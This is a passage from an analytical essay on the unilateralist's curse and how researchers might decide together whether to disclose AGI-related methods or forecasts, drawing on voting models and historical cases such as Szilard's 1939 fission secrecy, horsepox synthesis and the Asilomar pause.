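The procedure has a bigger gap as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because openness is the default and researchers convene the committee only when someone wants to restrict something. A researcher who sees no danger in a method has no reason to call a meeting, so the person most likely to release something harmful may never face the committee. The procedure is much better at preventing the opposite mistake, in which a researcher uses a vague hazard as an excuse to hide her work. To prevent the curse, any colleague who knew of the insight would need the power to call the committee before publication, and the others would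 have to wait for its decision.

Navaie acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the code works, and he suggests trials with a journal, funder or laboratory. He also expects a laboratory that adopts it alone to lose ground to rivals that skip the reviews. He therefore wants conferences and journals to require parts of the code for important safety papers, funders to pay for independent checks, and regulators to write similar duties into their rules. However, a conference can't stop a researcher from publishing an essay on her own website about which method leads to AGI.

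## Objections to deferring, and the replies

A rule that stops one optimist from deciding for the group can let one pessimist block a useful disclosure. Suppose a company publishes a paper only if all five of its reviewers approve. The paper is beneficial, with a value of +1, but each reviewer independently has a 16% chance of judging it harmful. All five approve only 42% of the time, so the company wrongly blocks the paper 58% of the time. A disclosure worth −1 would be released equally often if any of five people could release it alone and each had a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial.

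Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as a form of the unilateralist's curse, "with merely the sign reversed". For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution that the others support. A reviewer who blocks a paper that her colleagues would pass is acting as unilaterally as an author who publishes a paper that her colleagues would hold back, so the curse doesn't justify giving every reviewer a veto.

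The company could ask for fewer approvals. If the five reviewers judge independently, the number required has these effects:

| Approvals needed | Disclosure worth −1 gets out | Disclosure worth +1 stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

If good and harmful papers are equally common, a simple majority is the best rule unless one kind of mistake is more than about five times as bad as the other. If releasing a harmful paper is between 5 and 150 times as bad as suppressing a good one, the company should require four of the five approvals. It should require all five only if the ratio is above about 150. Someone who fears that a training method could lead to human extinction might accept a ratio that high. But if the paper is a warning about extinction, suppressing it could be as disastrous as releasing a dangerous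 method, so it is hard to justify letting one person veto it.

Real laboratories may be closer to the bottom row of the table than they realise. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, researchers at Google DeepMind need several approvals to publish. If three approvers can each refuse alone, they will block a paper worth +1 about 40% of the time.

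### When the whole group leans the same way

Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose a disclosure is worth −1, but the voters all work for a company that would profit from it, and each overrates it by 1.5 units on average. Each of them then wrongly favours disclosure 69% of the time. A majority of five gets it wrong 83% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always does. (A circle of cautious safety researchers who all underrate disclosure by the same amount would suppress a claim worth +1 just as often.)

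Adding more employees to the vote makes this problem worse, but replacing some of them with unbiased outsiders reduces it. The majority is wrong 46% of the time if outsiders replace two of the five employees, and 22% of the time if they replace three. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggests using panels of outside experts to help decide whether to publish AI research. Such panels would help if the experts did not share the employees' financial interests or training.

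People also have to feel free to disagree. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". The commenter argues that anyone who worries about the curse will be tempted to discourage intellectual dissent, even though agreement is worth much more when people have thought independently.

Secrecy can keep outsiders from noticing a mistake that insiders share. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They asked to withhold its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues describe how other laboratories later tested the strain and contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. The researchers and the journal acted responsibly given what they believed, but withholding the sequence meant that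 few groups could check the findings or work on a treatment.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rule covers the people who could make the disclosure, who are fairly easy to identify but may not be the right ones to decide.

Suppose a researcher and four others could each publish an essay arguing that a neglected training method leads to AGI. Three of the five are in favour, so they would publish if they put it to a majority vote. But they know about the method partly because they chose to work on it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that others may have judged such work harmful and never developed the ability to do it. If ten equally competent researchers dropped the method for this reason, and eight of them oppose publication, a vote among all fifteen would be ten to five against.

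Everyone affected by AGI could also have a claim to vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could take an action. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. In that case it may be morally better to count the views of the millions. However, the public can't judge the essay without knowing about the method, and telling them about the method would be publishing it. Those who know the method could instead ask whether most people, if they understood it, would want it released to a world that didn't yet have it.

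The public would probably vote against releasing the method if they thought it would mainly help careless developers. They might well vote for a plain warning that AGI is near, even if most employees at AI laboratories preferred to keep quiet. On both the method and the warning, a vote among insiders could therefore go the opposite way from a vote among everyone affected.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that reviewers use a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" to imagine how research would affect other people. Rawls asked people to choose the principles of a society without knowing their own place in it. Reviewers would weigh a paper's risks and benefits from several social positions. Doing so could show them harms they would otherwise miss, but they might still assume that other people share their opinions.

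There is also a case for excluding from the vote anyone who would disclose whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project that one of them intends to carry out regardless. It seems unfair for that nation to influence the others without accepting the same limits, and excluding it might encourage nations to abide by votes. But suppose one of the three supporters of the AGI essay intends to publish regardless. Without her, the vote is tied at two to two, so the others stay silent, and she publishes anyway. Excluding her matters more when a claim has an effect only if several people make it.

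Anyone who knows how people will vote can get the result they want by choosing the voters. A laboratory should therefore decide who votes on each type of claim before anyone has a particular claim to make. It might let outside experts decide about methods and include representatives of the public in decisions about warnings.

### What silence tells a researcher

When nobody else has disclosed an insight, a cautious researcher may conclude that the others know something she doesn't. *The unilateralist's curse: an explanation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this reasoning to someone who has the blueprint for an AGI and is considering deploying it. If others have the blueprint and haven't deployed it, they probably have a good reason. But the post also mentions that others may not have acted because they haven't thought about it much, or because they support the idea but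 think their time is better spent elsewhere.

She should infer less from the others' silence if they may not have had the insight. In the earlier example, where private signals are right 75% of the time, suppose four others all had the insight and followed their own signals. Their silence then lowers her confidence that disclosure is good from 75% to 4%. If each had only a 50% chance of having the insight, her confidence falls to 44%, and if each had a 10% chance, it falls only to 71%.

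Fear has a similar effect. If all four had the idea, but half the people who favour disclosure are too afraid to speak, her confidence again falls to 44%. Cashman describes a "credible poll" that could count the frightened supporters. An administrator verifies who is responding but publishes only the number who agree. Employees could use one to learn whether their colleagues expect AGI soon. Like his Social Assurance Contract, the poll is better suited to disclosing when people expect AGI than to disclosing a secret method.

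Some people deliberately hold back, and others never learn that they did. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of biologists who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially dangerous result. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommends keeping a record of papers that reviewers reject because of their risk, so that a later researcher could see that somebody had considered a similar paper and decided against it. Like Navaie's record, though, it could tip off rivals.

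In practice, a researcher can answer this objection by finding out why others are silent before she treats their silence as a vote against disclosure. If she can't find out, she should estimate how many of them probably had the insight, and be especially careful not to count people who have never worked on the problem.

### People who ignore the rule

Deference norms assume that everyone who could disclose an insight wants the common good. But AI companies also want profits, and states want power over their rivals. A deference norm may therefore silence only the conscientious people who follow it.

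Suppose twenty people could make a disclosure worth −1, and ten of them agree to stay silent. If the other ten judge independently and without bias, the agreement helps a little, lowering the chance that at least one person discloses from 97% to 82%. But if those ten overrate disclosure by half a unit because they expect to profit from it, the chance is over 97% despite the agreement. The agreement then prevents almost nothing, and the public hears only from people who expect to profit.

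Self-interest doesn't always favour disclosure, though. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. A company that wants to keep its lead has reason to hide a valuable training method, even if it has never considered the unilateralist's curse. It has less reason to hide a forecast or a demonstration that attracts investors. An agreement among careful researchers may therefore last longer if it covers methods than if it covers forecasts.

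Even a company that publishes nothing can lose its secrets when employees leave. Fortune reports that 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the preceding twelve months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Researchers at Zeki, which compiled the figures, suspect that DeepMind's publication rules made it less attractive to scientists. The departures coincided with the rules, but that doesn't show the rules caused them. Still, a policy that drives researchers to rivals could spread a method faster than publishing it after six months would.

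A company's review can also suppress what the public needs to know. The new rules reportedly made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the institutions people defer to may be biased. An employee who defers to her employer about a commercially damaging safety result relies on the judgment of people who have a strong interest in the answer. An outside panel would be better, though her contract may forbid her to consult one.

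Careful researchers can still vote, but they should take into account how people outside the group are likely to act. If a rival will probably publish within three months, the group has to decide whether releasing earlier, with a warning and some safety advice, is better than letting the rival publish first. If nobody outside the group is close to the discovery, its members can vote as if the group were alone.

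### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own proposal. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have improved past decisions, because many advances began with people whose contemporaries opposed them and whose institutions tried to stop them.

*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* builds on a concession in an earlier version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper that conformity might have required Galileo to stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The essay adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for hand-washing; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of nuclear attack as a false alarm. It argues that people already conform out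 of loyalty and fear of punishment, and that finding a better way of doing things is hard enough without another rule favoring conformity. It also argues that where caution really matters, as with weapons technology, the dangers are well known and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. The essay recommends arguing about specific harms instead of appealing to the curse.

Several of these examples are weaker than they look. Schindler and Tubman defied people who did not share their concern for the victims, so the principle of conformity would not have required them to defer. Petrov had to judge an alarm during his own shift, and it's unclear whether anyone else was in the same position. Galileo and Semmelweis are better examples, because others could have made the same claims and mostly didn't. But other people could test their claims, and a mistaken theory of astronomy would have done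 little lasting harm.

Bostrom and colleagues also suspect that successes are easier to remember than failures. If ninety people each do one unit of harm by acting alone and ten each do twenty units of good, the net result is 110 units of good, and most histories will be about the ten. A rule that stopped everyone would be a mistake, but one that stopped most of the ninety and few of the ten would be an improvement. Nobody has compiled a fair sample, which would also need to include people who considered acting and decided not to.

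Their other reply is that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference in the past, in which case removing the curse alone could make matters worse. Suppose four people are already so timid that each discloses only when the benefit seems greater than 1, which happens to be the best threshold for a group of four. There is then a 94% chance that at least one of them makes a disclosure worth +1. If they read about the curse and raise their threshold to 2, the chance falls to 50%. Bostrom and colleagues think that science now rewards originality and may have little remaining bias against acting alone. That is plausible for publishing a clever method, since researchers build careers on being first, but much less plausible for an employee who could lose her job for giving a warning.

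### Ellsberg's leak

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case where the principle appears to give the wrong answer. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the think tank RAND, worked on a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam, later known as the Pentagon Papers. UMass Amherst's *Wouldn't you go to prison to help end this war?* describes how he became one of very few people to read all 7,000 pages, concluded that successive presidents had lied about the war, and began copying the study in 1969. Most of his peers with access presumably opposed leaking it, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would probably have kept quiet.

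Ellsberg first tried to get someone else to release the Pentagon Papers. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg leaked his Vietnam secrets to senators first. They balked* reports that he spent a year and a half giving the papers to antiwar members of Congress, who all declined to make them public. In *Pentagon Papers*, Ellsberg recalls that an aide to Senator Fulbright suggested giving the study to the New York Times, then looked through a list of senators and couldn't find one who was likely to release it. At least one office seems to have wanted the study released without taking the risk itself, so it is hard to read the refusals as judgments against disclosure.

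Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the answer might change if the imagined voters included outsiders. Some polling on the Pentagon Papers supports this. Gallup (2021) reports that in late June 1971, 57% of American adults had heard of the newspaper articles about the papers. Of those, 58% said that publishing them was right and about 30% said it was wrong. But they were judging after publication, when they could see what the papers contained. *The Polls* (1971) describes a Harris survey from that summer in which 70% agreed that newspapers should not publish such documents if there was any doubt about national security, while 58% agreed that a democracy must tell people the truth about how it got into the war. Someone trying to imagine the public's vote in advance could have reached either answer, depending on how they worded the question.

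The Pentagon Papers are better evidence against deferring to implicated colleagues than against deferring in general. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* points out that many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed. An AI company's staff might have a similar conflict of interest when voting on whether to reveal that the company had misled regulators about how close it was to AGI. Like Ellsberg's leak, that disclosure would tell the public about decisions already made. An essay explaining how to build AGI would also help rivals, so Ellsberg's example supports publishing it much less.

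### Where society can't correct the mistake

In many areas, society benefits when individuals ignore the majority. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) models a group searching many boxes for one target, where each person has a private clue. If everyone opens the box their own clue favours, somebody finds the target at least as often as when they all open the group's most popular choice. Suppose five researchers are choosing among ten training methods, only one of which works. Each has a 30% chance of picking it, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine. The chance that somebody tests the right method is 83% if each tests their own choice, but only about 46% if they all test the most popular one.

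A search for good research methods can succeed if just one researcher guesses right, and the wrong guesses do little harm. But when a result is dangerous to disclose, one researcher who wrongly judges it safe can do the damage by publishing it. Researchers can therefore follow their own hunches about which methods to study and still agree to vote on which results to publish.

Armstrong makes a similar point about society as a whole. Investors fund entrepreneurs whose ideas most people think are worthless, and most of those ideas fail without doing much harm. Courts and academic debate also get useful results from people who are biased or mistaken. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. But Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the world's objections, because countries have learned to negotiate such matters and share information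 in the process.

The exceptions are extreme risks, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong places future AI in all three groups. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch pollution, so nothing stopped the inventor of leaded petrol from doing enormous damage. When critics questioned experiments that could make influenza viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those methods work for ordinary laboratory risks but were not designed for a possible pandemic. Armstrong thought large technology companies should be especially careful, because they can release a product to many people at once and governments will struggle to restrict it after it becomes popular.

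Armstrong's exceptions fit methods and demonstrations better than forecasts. A mistaken forecast can waste money or alarm a government, but other forecasters can quickly criticise it. Once a company releases a working method for building AGI, criticism can't undo the release. His argument is also hard to apply in practice, because people most need an institution to defer to in fields where nobody has yet built a good one. They may have to create it themselves, as the recombinant DNA researchers did.

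### Which objections defeat deference

If many people who don't follow the deferral rule are likely to release the same information soon, deferring has drawbacks and almost no benefit. Changing the voting procedure can't fix that, so a researcher in this position should decide how to release the information safely, or do something more useful than keeping quiet.

Deferring to a particular group can be worse than acting alone if its members share a bias. If everyone else at a company overrates a harmful disclosure by 1.5 units, an unbiased employee acting alone would be wrong 16% of the time, while a vote of five biased colleagues would be wrong 83% of the time. But an employee who loses a vote will often think she is the unbiased one. Before overruling her colleagues, she should ask people who don't share their interests. If those people agree with her colleagues, she should probably give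 way.

The objections about vetoes, membership and silence are reasons to improve the rule by using votes instead of vetoes, choosing the voters in advance, and counting only people who have considered the question. The historical objection limits how widely the rule should apply. A researcher has good reason to defer before publishing a dangerous method that nobody could take back, but much less reason to defer before telling the public that she expects AGI within three years.

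## Does silence hold, and does it delay anyone? Evidence from physics and biology

Scientists have tried several times to keep dangerous discoveries secret. The best-documented attempt began in early 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish what they were learning about uranium. Historians have worked out who agreed, who refused, and what happened in the countries Szilard feared. This makes the case a good test of whether a group can stay silent and whether its silence delays anyone else.

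### Szilard's request

In 1933 Szilard realised that if one neutron could make an atom release two more, the process could repeat itself and release enormous energy. He patented this idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science. They had good reason to doubt the reaction, because the patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody then knew to exist, as the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014).

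In January 1939 physicists learned of such a process, the fission of uranium. Whether it could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released, and only two groups were trying to find out. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot's group was in Paris.

Szilard wanted both groups to keep their results secret, but Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming that a bomb could be built and taking precautions.

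On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission and didn't mention secrecy. When no cable arrived for several weeks, the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had just made the same discovery, and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi still disagreed, but he said he would accept the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. Bostrom and colleagues later recommended this kind of vote, which in this case restrained Fermi, who disliked secrecy the most.

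On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to the physicists in Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington that had related results. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but went along with it, leaving only the Paris group to agree.

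### Why Paris refused

Joliot's group turned the proposal down about a week later. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed money to develop it, which would be harder to raise if someone else published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. And they thought the secret was already out, because an American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery before them.

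On 7 April they sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. (The true average is about 2.5.) The journal printed it on 22 April, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy and published too.

The unilateralist's curse explains only part of this failure. With two laboratories and V\* = −1, silence has a 71% chance of holding in the model, so the problem wasn't that there were too many people to restrain. Joliot sincerely rated publication more highly than Szilard did, as the model assumes, but he was also competing for priority and funding and had been misinformed about what others had published.

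The other groups had agreed to wait, so silence depended on the French. The French didn't know this and thought their own silence would achieve nothing because somebody else would publish. Weart suggests that they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

### What publication changed

The April note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences at about the same time. Weart concludes that the note set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

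For the German part of this claim to hold, the note of 22 April must have prompted the letters within about a week, since *Piles of piles* (2020) also dates Harteck's approach to April 1939 and Joos made his in the same month. That is possible, but Joos wrote after hearing a colleague's talk, and all the letter writers could have read the March note or one of the news stories about explosive chain reactions. Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, later gave another explanation, that Berlin had heard of American military funding for atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that the United States had not funded a bomb before the war, so it's unclear what he meant.

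French silence would probably have delayed other countries by months at most. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a nuclear reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. None of them published this conclusion, so none learned it from another's paper. But Szilard's agreement would have needed to last only five months, because scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939.

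### The silence that held

American physicists kept publishing after September 1939 because their country was neutral. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also asked the government's uranium committee to consider extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet built reputations. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

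In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper and asked whether he should publish it. Turner thought the idea too speculative to do any harm. Szilard saw that it mattered a great deal, and Weart describes it as the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication. He had misjudged the hazard, and asking one well-informed reader was enough to correct the mistake. (The delay may not have kept the idea from Germany, since Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached much the same conclusion there that July.)

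Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley didn't ask, because they hadn't seen that their discovery of the first step in Turner's process was connected with bombs. The *Physical Review* published it on 15 June. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin win support for a better system. Journal editors agreed to send every paper on uranium fission to a committee that he chaired. The committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones among a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

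Within weeks, American fission research had disappeared from the journals. The system was still working after the discovery of plutonium that December. Glenn Seaborg's group submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to a review in Inference.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed for several reasons. Nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, John Tate, who supported secrecy. The committee saw every relevant paper, including those whose authors saw no danger in them, so it could have caught a paper like McMillan and Abelson's. Authors didn't have to give up credit for their discoveries. Above all, Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

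Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's 1939 campaign failed but got physicists thinking about secrecy and led to their first serious system of security review. Civilian officials later took over that system, followed by the Army.

The secrecy was never complete. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that two Soviet physicists relied on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee scientist in Britain, for an important calculation. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it.

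### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The kind of reactor these physicists were planning needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was convenient and fairly cheap, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. Then George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to withhold it, and he did.

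In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured much stronger absorption in German graphite, and Germany concentrated on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart argued that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* attributes Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to an error by Bothe, and notes that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply. If this account is right, withholding the American value may have kept Germany from building a reactor.

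In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject the story of Bothe's mistake. They recalculated his results from the German wartime reports using modern data. His figure for the graphite's neutron absorption was about 20% too high, mostly because he used a standard value that American physicists also had wrong. Even with the corrected figure, his graphite absorbed more neutrons than any of the American samples, because it contained more impurities.

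The Germans also found out about the impurities. Wilhelm Hanle reported them in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. In February 1942 Army reviewers acknowledged the impurities but still rejected graphite, because they considered purer graphite practically impossible to make. Germany was short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and needed it for steel. The Americans were little better off until the winter of 1941–42, when they learned of an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania. They then used the highest wartime priority to take over the largest graphite manufacturer's production.

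The secret number would have surprised the Germans less than Weart supposed, because Heisenberg had predicted the same value for pure carbon in 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi got this value partly through experimental errors, and the Americans got a higher one when they repeated the experiment in 1942. Still, publishing Fermi's value in spring 1940 would have given the Germans a measurement to compare with Bothe's, and they might have looked for purer graphite nearly a year sooner. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940, but Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of a purification process that would not have removed the most harmful impurity.

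On this evidence, withholding the number probably delayed Germany's understanding by some months but was not the reason Germany failed to build a working reactor. It also hindered the Allies, because British researchers, following the French physicists who had escaped to England, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice too.

### The missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, tried to keep up with uranium research while serving at the front. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign articles on the subject had stopped appearing. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret and were trying to build a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science, and to Stalin. An Atomic Heritage Foundation timeline dates the letters to Kurchatov and Stalin to 1942.

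Evidence suggests that espionage, rather than Flerov's letters, started the Soviet bomb project. Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, and *Periodic Table of chemical elements and Soviet atomic project* (2019) names intelligence reports as the basis for the order. According to Holloway, a British report that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, but Soviet officials did nothing with it because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of intelligence, suspected a trap. In Holloway's account, later information about German work led to the order. Flerov may have helped to persuade people, but Stalin would probably have ordered the study without him.

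Open publication had already alerted other Soviet scientists. In February 1941, Maslov drew on research papers, most of them published abroad, when he urged the government to organise work on atomic weapons (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

None of these warnings produced a large project. The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 had far more effect on Stalin than any published paper, missing paper or spy's report. Holloway estimates that at most about a thousand people were working on the Soviet bomb early that year. After the bombing, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, many of them mining uranium.

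### Racing against a rival who has stopped

Joseph Rotblat broke his silence about uranium and confided in his British colleagues because he feared Germany would build the bomb first. Bostrom and colleagues trace the British project to him, which probably overstates his influence. Thomson had decided to warn the government in spring 1939, and Holloway traces the project to a 1940 memorandum by Peierls and Otto Frisch. If Rotblat had stayed silent, Britain would probably have gone ahead at about the same time.

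In autumn 1944 a British associate told Rotblat that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. Rotblat promptly resigned from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. He was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he revealed why he had left.

Cases like this make Haydn Belfield worry, in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), that people who care about AI safety will support a crash programme to build AGI out of fear of a rival, most likely an American programme out of fear of a Chinese one. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a German bomb, but Germany decided against a full programme in 1942. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg worked at RAND to counter a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but there was no such lead. Belfield thinks these fears may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade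 and long-range missiles by about five years.

Wellerstein's account weakens the first example. He told Grace that the Einstein letter led only to a modest committee, and that the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without it. In his view, the American effort became a serious programme when the British convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, that a bomb was practical. This reduces Szilard's responsibility but doesn't refute Belfield's broader point, because the British case also began with scientists warning a government about a weapon.

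One reader of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was a real possibility in 1939. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew then, but finds it more troubling that learning the truth didn't stop the build-up. Another reader said that two examples can't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and made no claim about how often such mistakes happen. He also mentions an underestimate, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb and it took four years.

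Secrecy helped prolong both of the mistakes Belfield describes. German scientists stopped publishing on fission in September 1939, so their journals would have looked much the same whether they were building a bomb or had given up. In 1961 the American government gave the estimate that ended the missile scare a classification above top secret. Belfield suggests watching whether leading AI researchers stop publishing, as one sign that a rival has begun a crash programme. The same method led Flerov to conclude correctly that the United States had begun a nuclear programme, but it would have given the wrong answer about Germany in 1943.

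### A magazine article and a synthetic virus

In the late 1970s the journalist Howard Morland worked out the general mechanism of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive* prepared to print his article. In March 1979 the American government obtained a court order blocking publication. That September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, another outsider, with similar information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article in November.

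By then five countries had tested hydrogen bombs (Bostrom and colleagues count only four that knew the mechanism). Governments had kept the mechanism out of print for more than twenty years, but other governments had still discovered or obtained it. Nobody knows how many outsiders could have worked it out. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, and without it somebody else would probably have published the mechanism within a few years. A country also needs materials and factories to build such a weapon.

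People had used this argument against nuclear secrecy since 1945. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that former Manhattan Project scientists insisted there was "no secret to be kept". Bush made a related point to President Truman in September 1945, writing that Americans could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

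The horsepox case involved much smaller institutions. By 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. Tonix, a company interested in a vaccine, funded the work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans discussed the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and the journal *Science* brought it to wider notice that July. Two leading journals rejected the full paper, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

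Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred pursues research that should be left alone. The same problem affects journals, because an author needs only one to accept a paper. If three journals each have an independent 80% chance of rejecting it, the chance that at least one accepts it is 49%. Even three rejections of the horsepox paper would have achieved little, because a conference talk and a press release had already revealed that the work was possible.

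Nobody has counted the laboratories that could have done the same work, so we can't say how strong the curse was. Commercial interest clearly played a part. The head of Tonix told NPR that he would not have been interested in synthesising horsepox if he had known a natural sample was available (Michigan Public, 2018). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, which Evans had tracked down in 2014, so a conversation about it might have removed a main reason for the experiment.

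Experts disagree about what the disclosure changed. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* calls it an instructive information hazard, because the published methods led to media coverage that spelled out the implications. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* argues that the experiment demonstrated an ability scientists already assumed they had. Both can be right if the main hazard was the attention. Press attention faded quickly. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) reports that hardly anyone seemed to notice when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised another relative of smallpox.

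### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists collectively paused some experiments in 1974. New techniques allowed them to combine DNA from different species, and some feared that they might accidentally create dangerous organisms. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Scientists appear to have observed the pause for those seven months. Without it, laboratories would probably have carried on with the experiments, which later turned out to be less dangerous than many feared.

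Berg's group publicly explained what worried them and asked others not to do certain experiments. A colleague who disagreed could argue openly, and nobody had to guess why the experiments had stopped. The pause was also short and had a clear purpose. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of the American ones depended on government grants. Companies had little at stake, since Genentech, which did most to commercialise the technique, wasn't founded until 1976.

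### What carries over to AI

In these cases, whether someone could check the work before publication mattered more than how many people were able to disclose it. Szilard failed to restrain two laboratories, while Breit restrained a whole country's physicists through the journals. AI researchers can post papers or essays online without an editor's approval, so an AI version of Breit's committee would have to work through employers. It would miss people outside the large companies and those who leave them.

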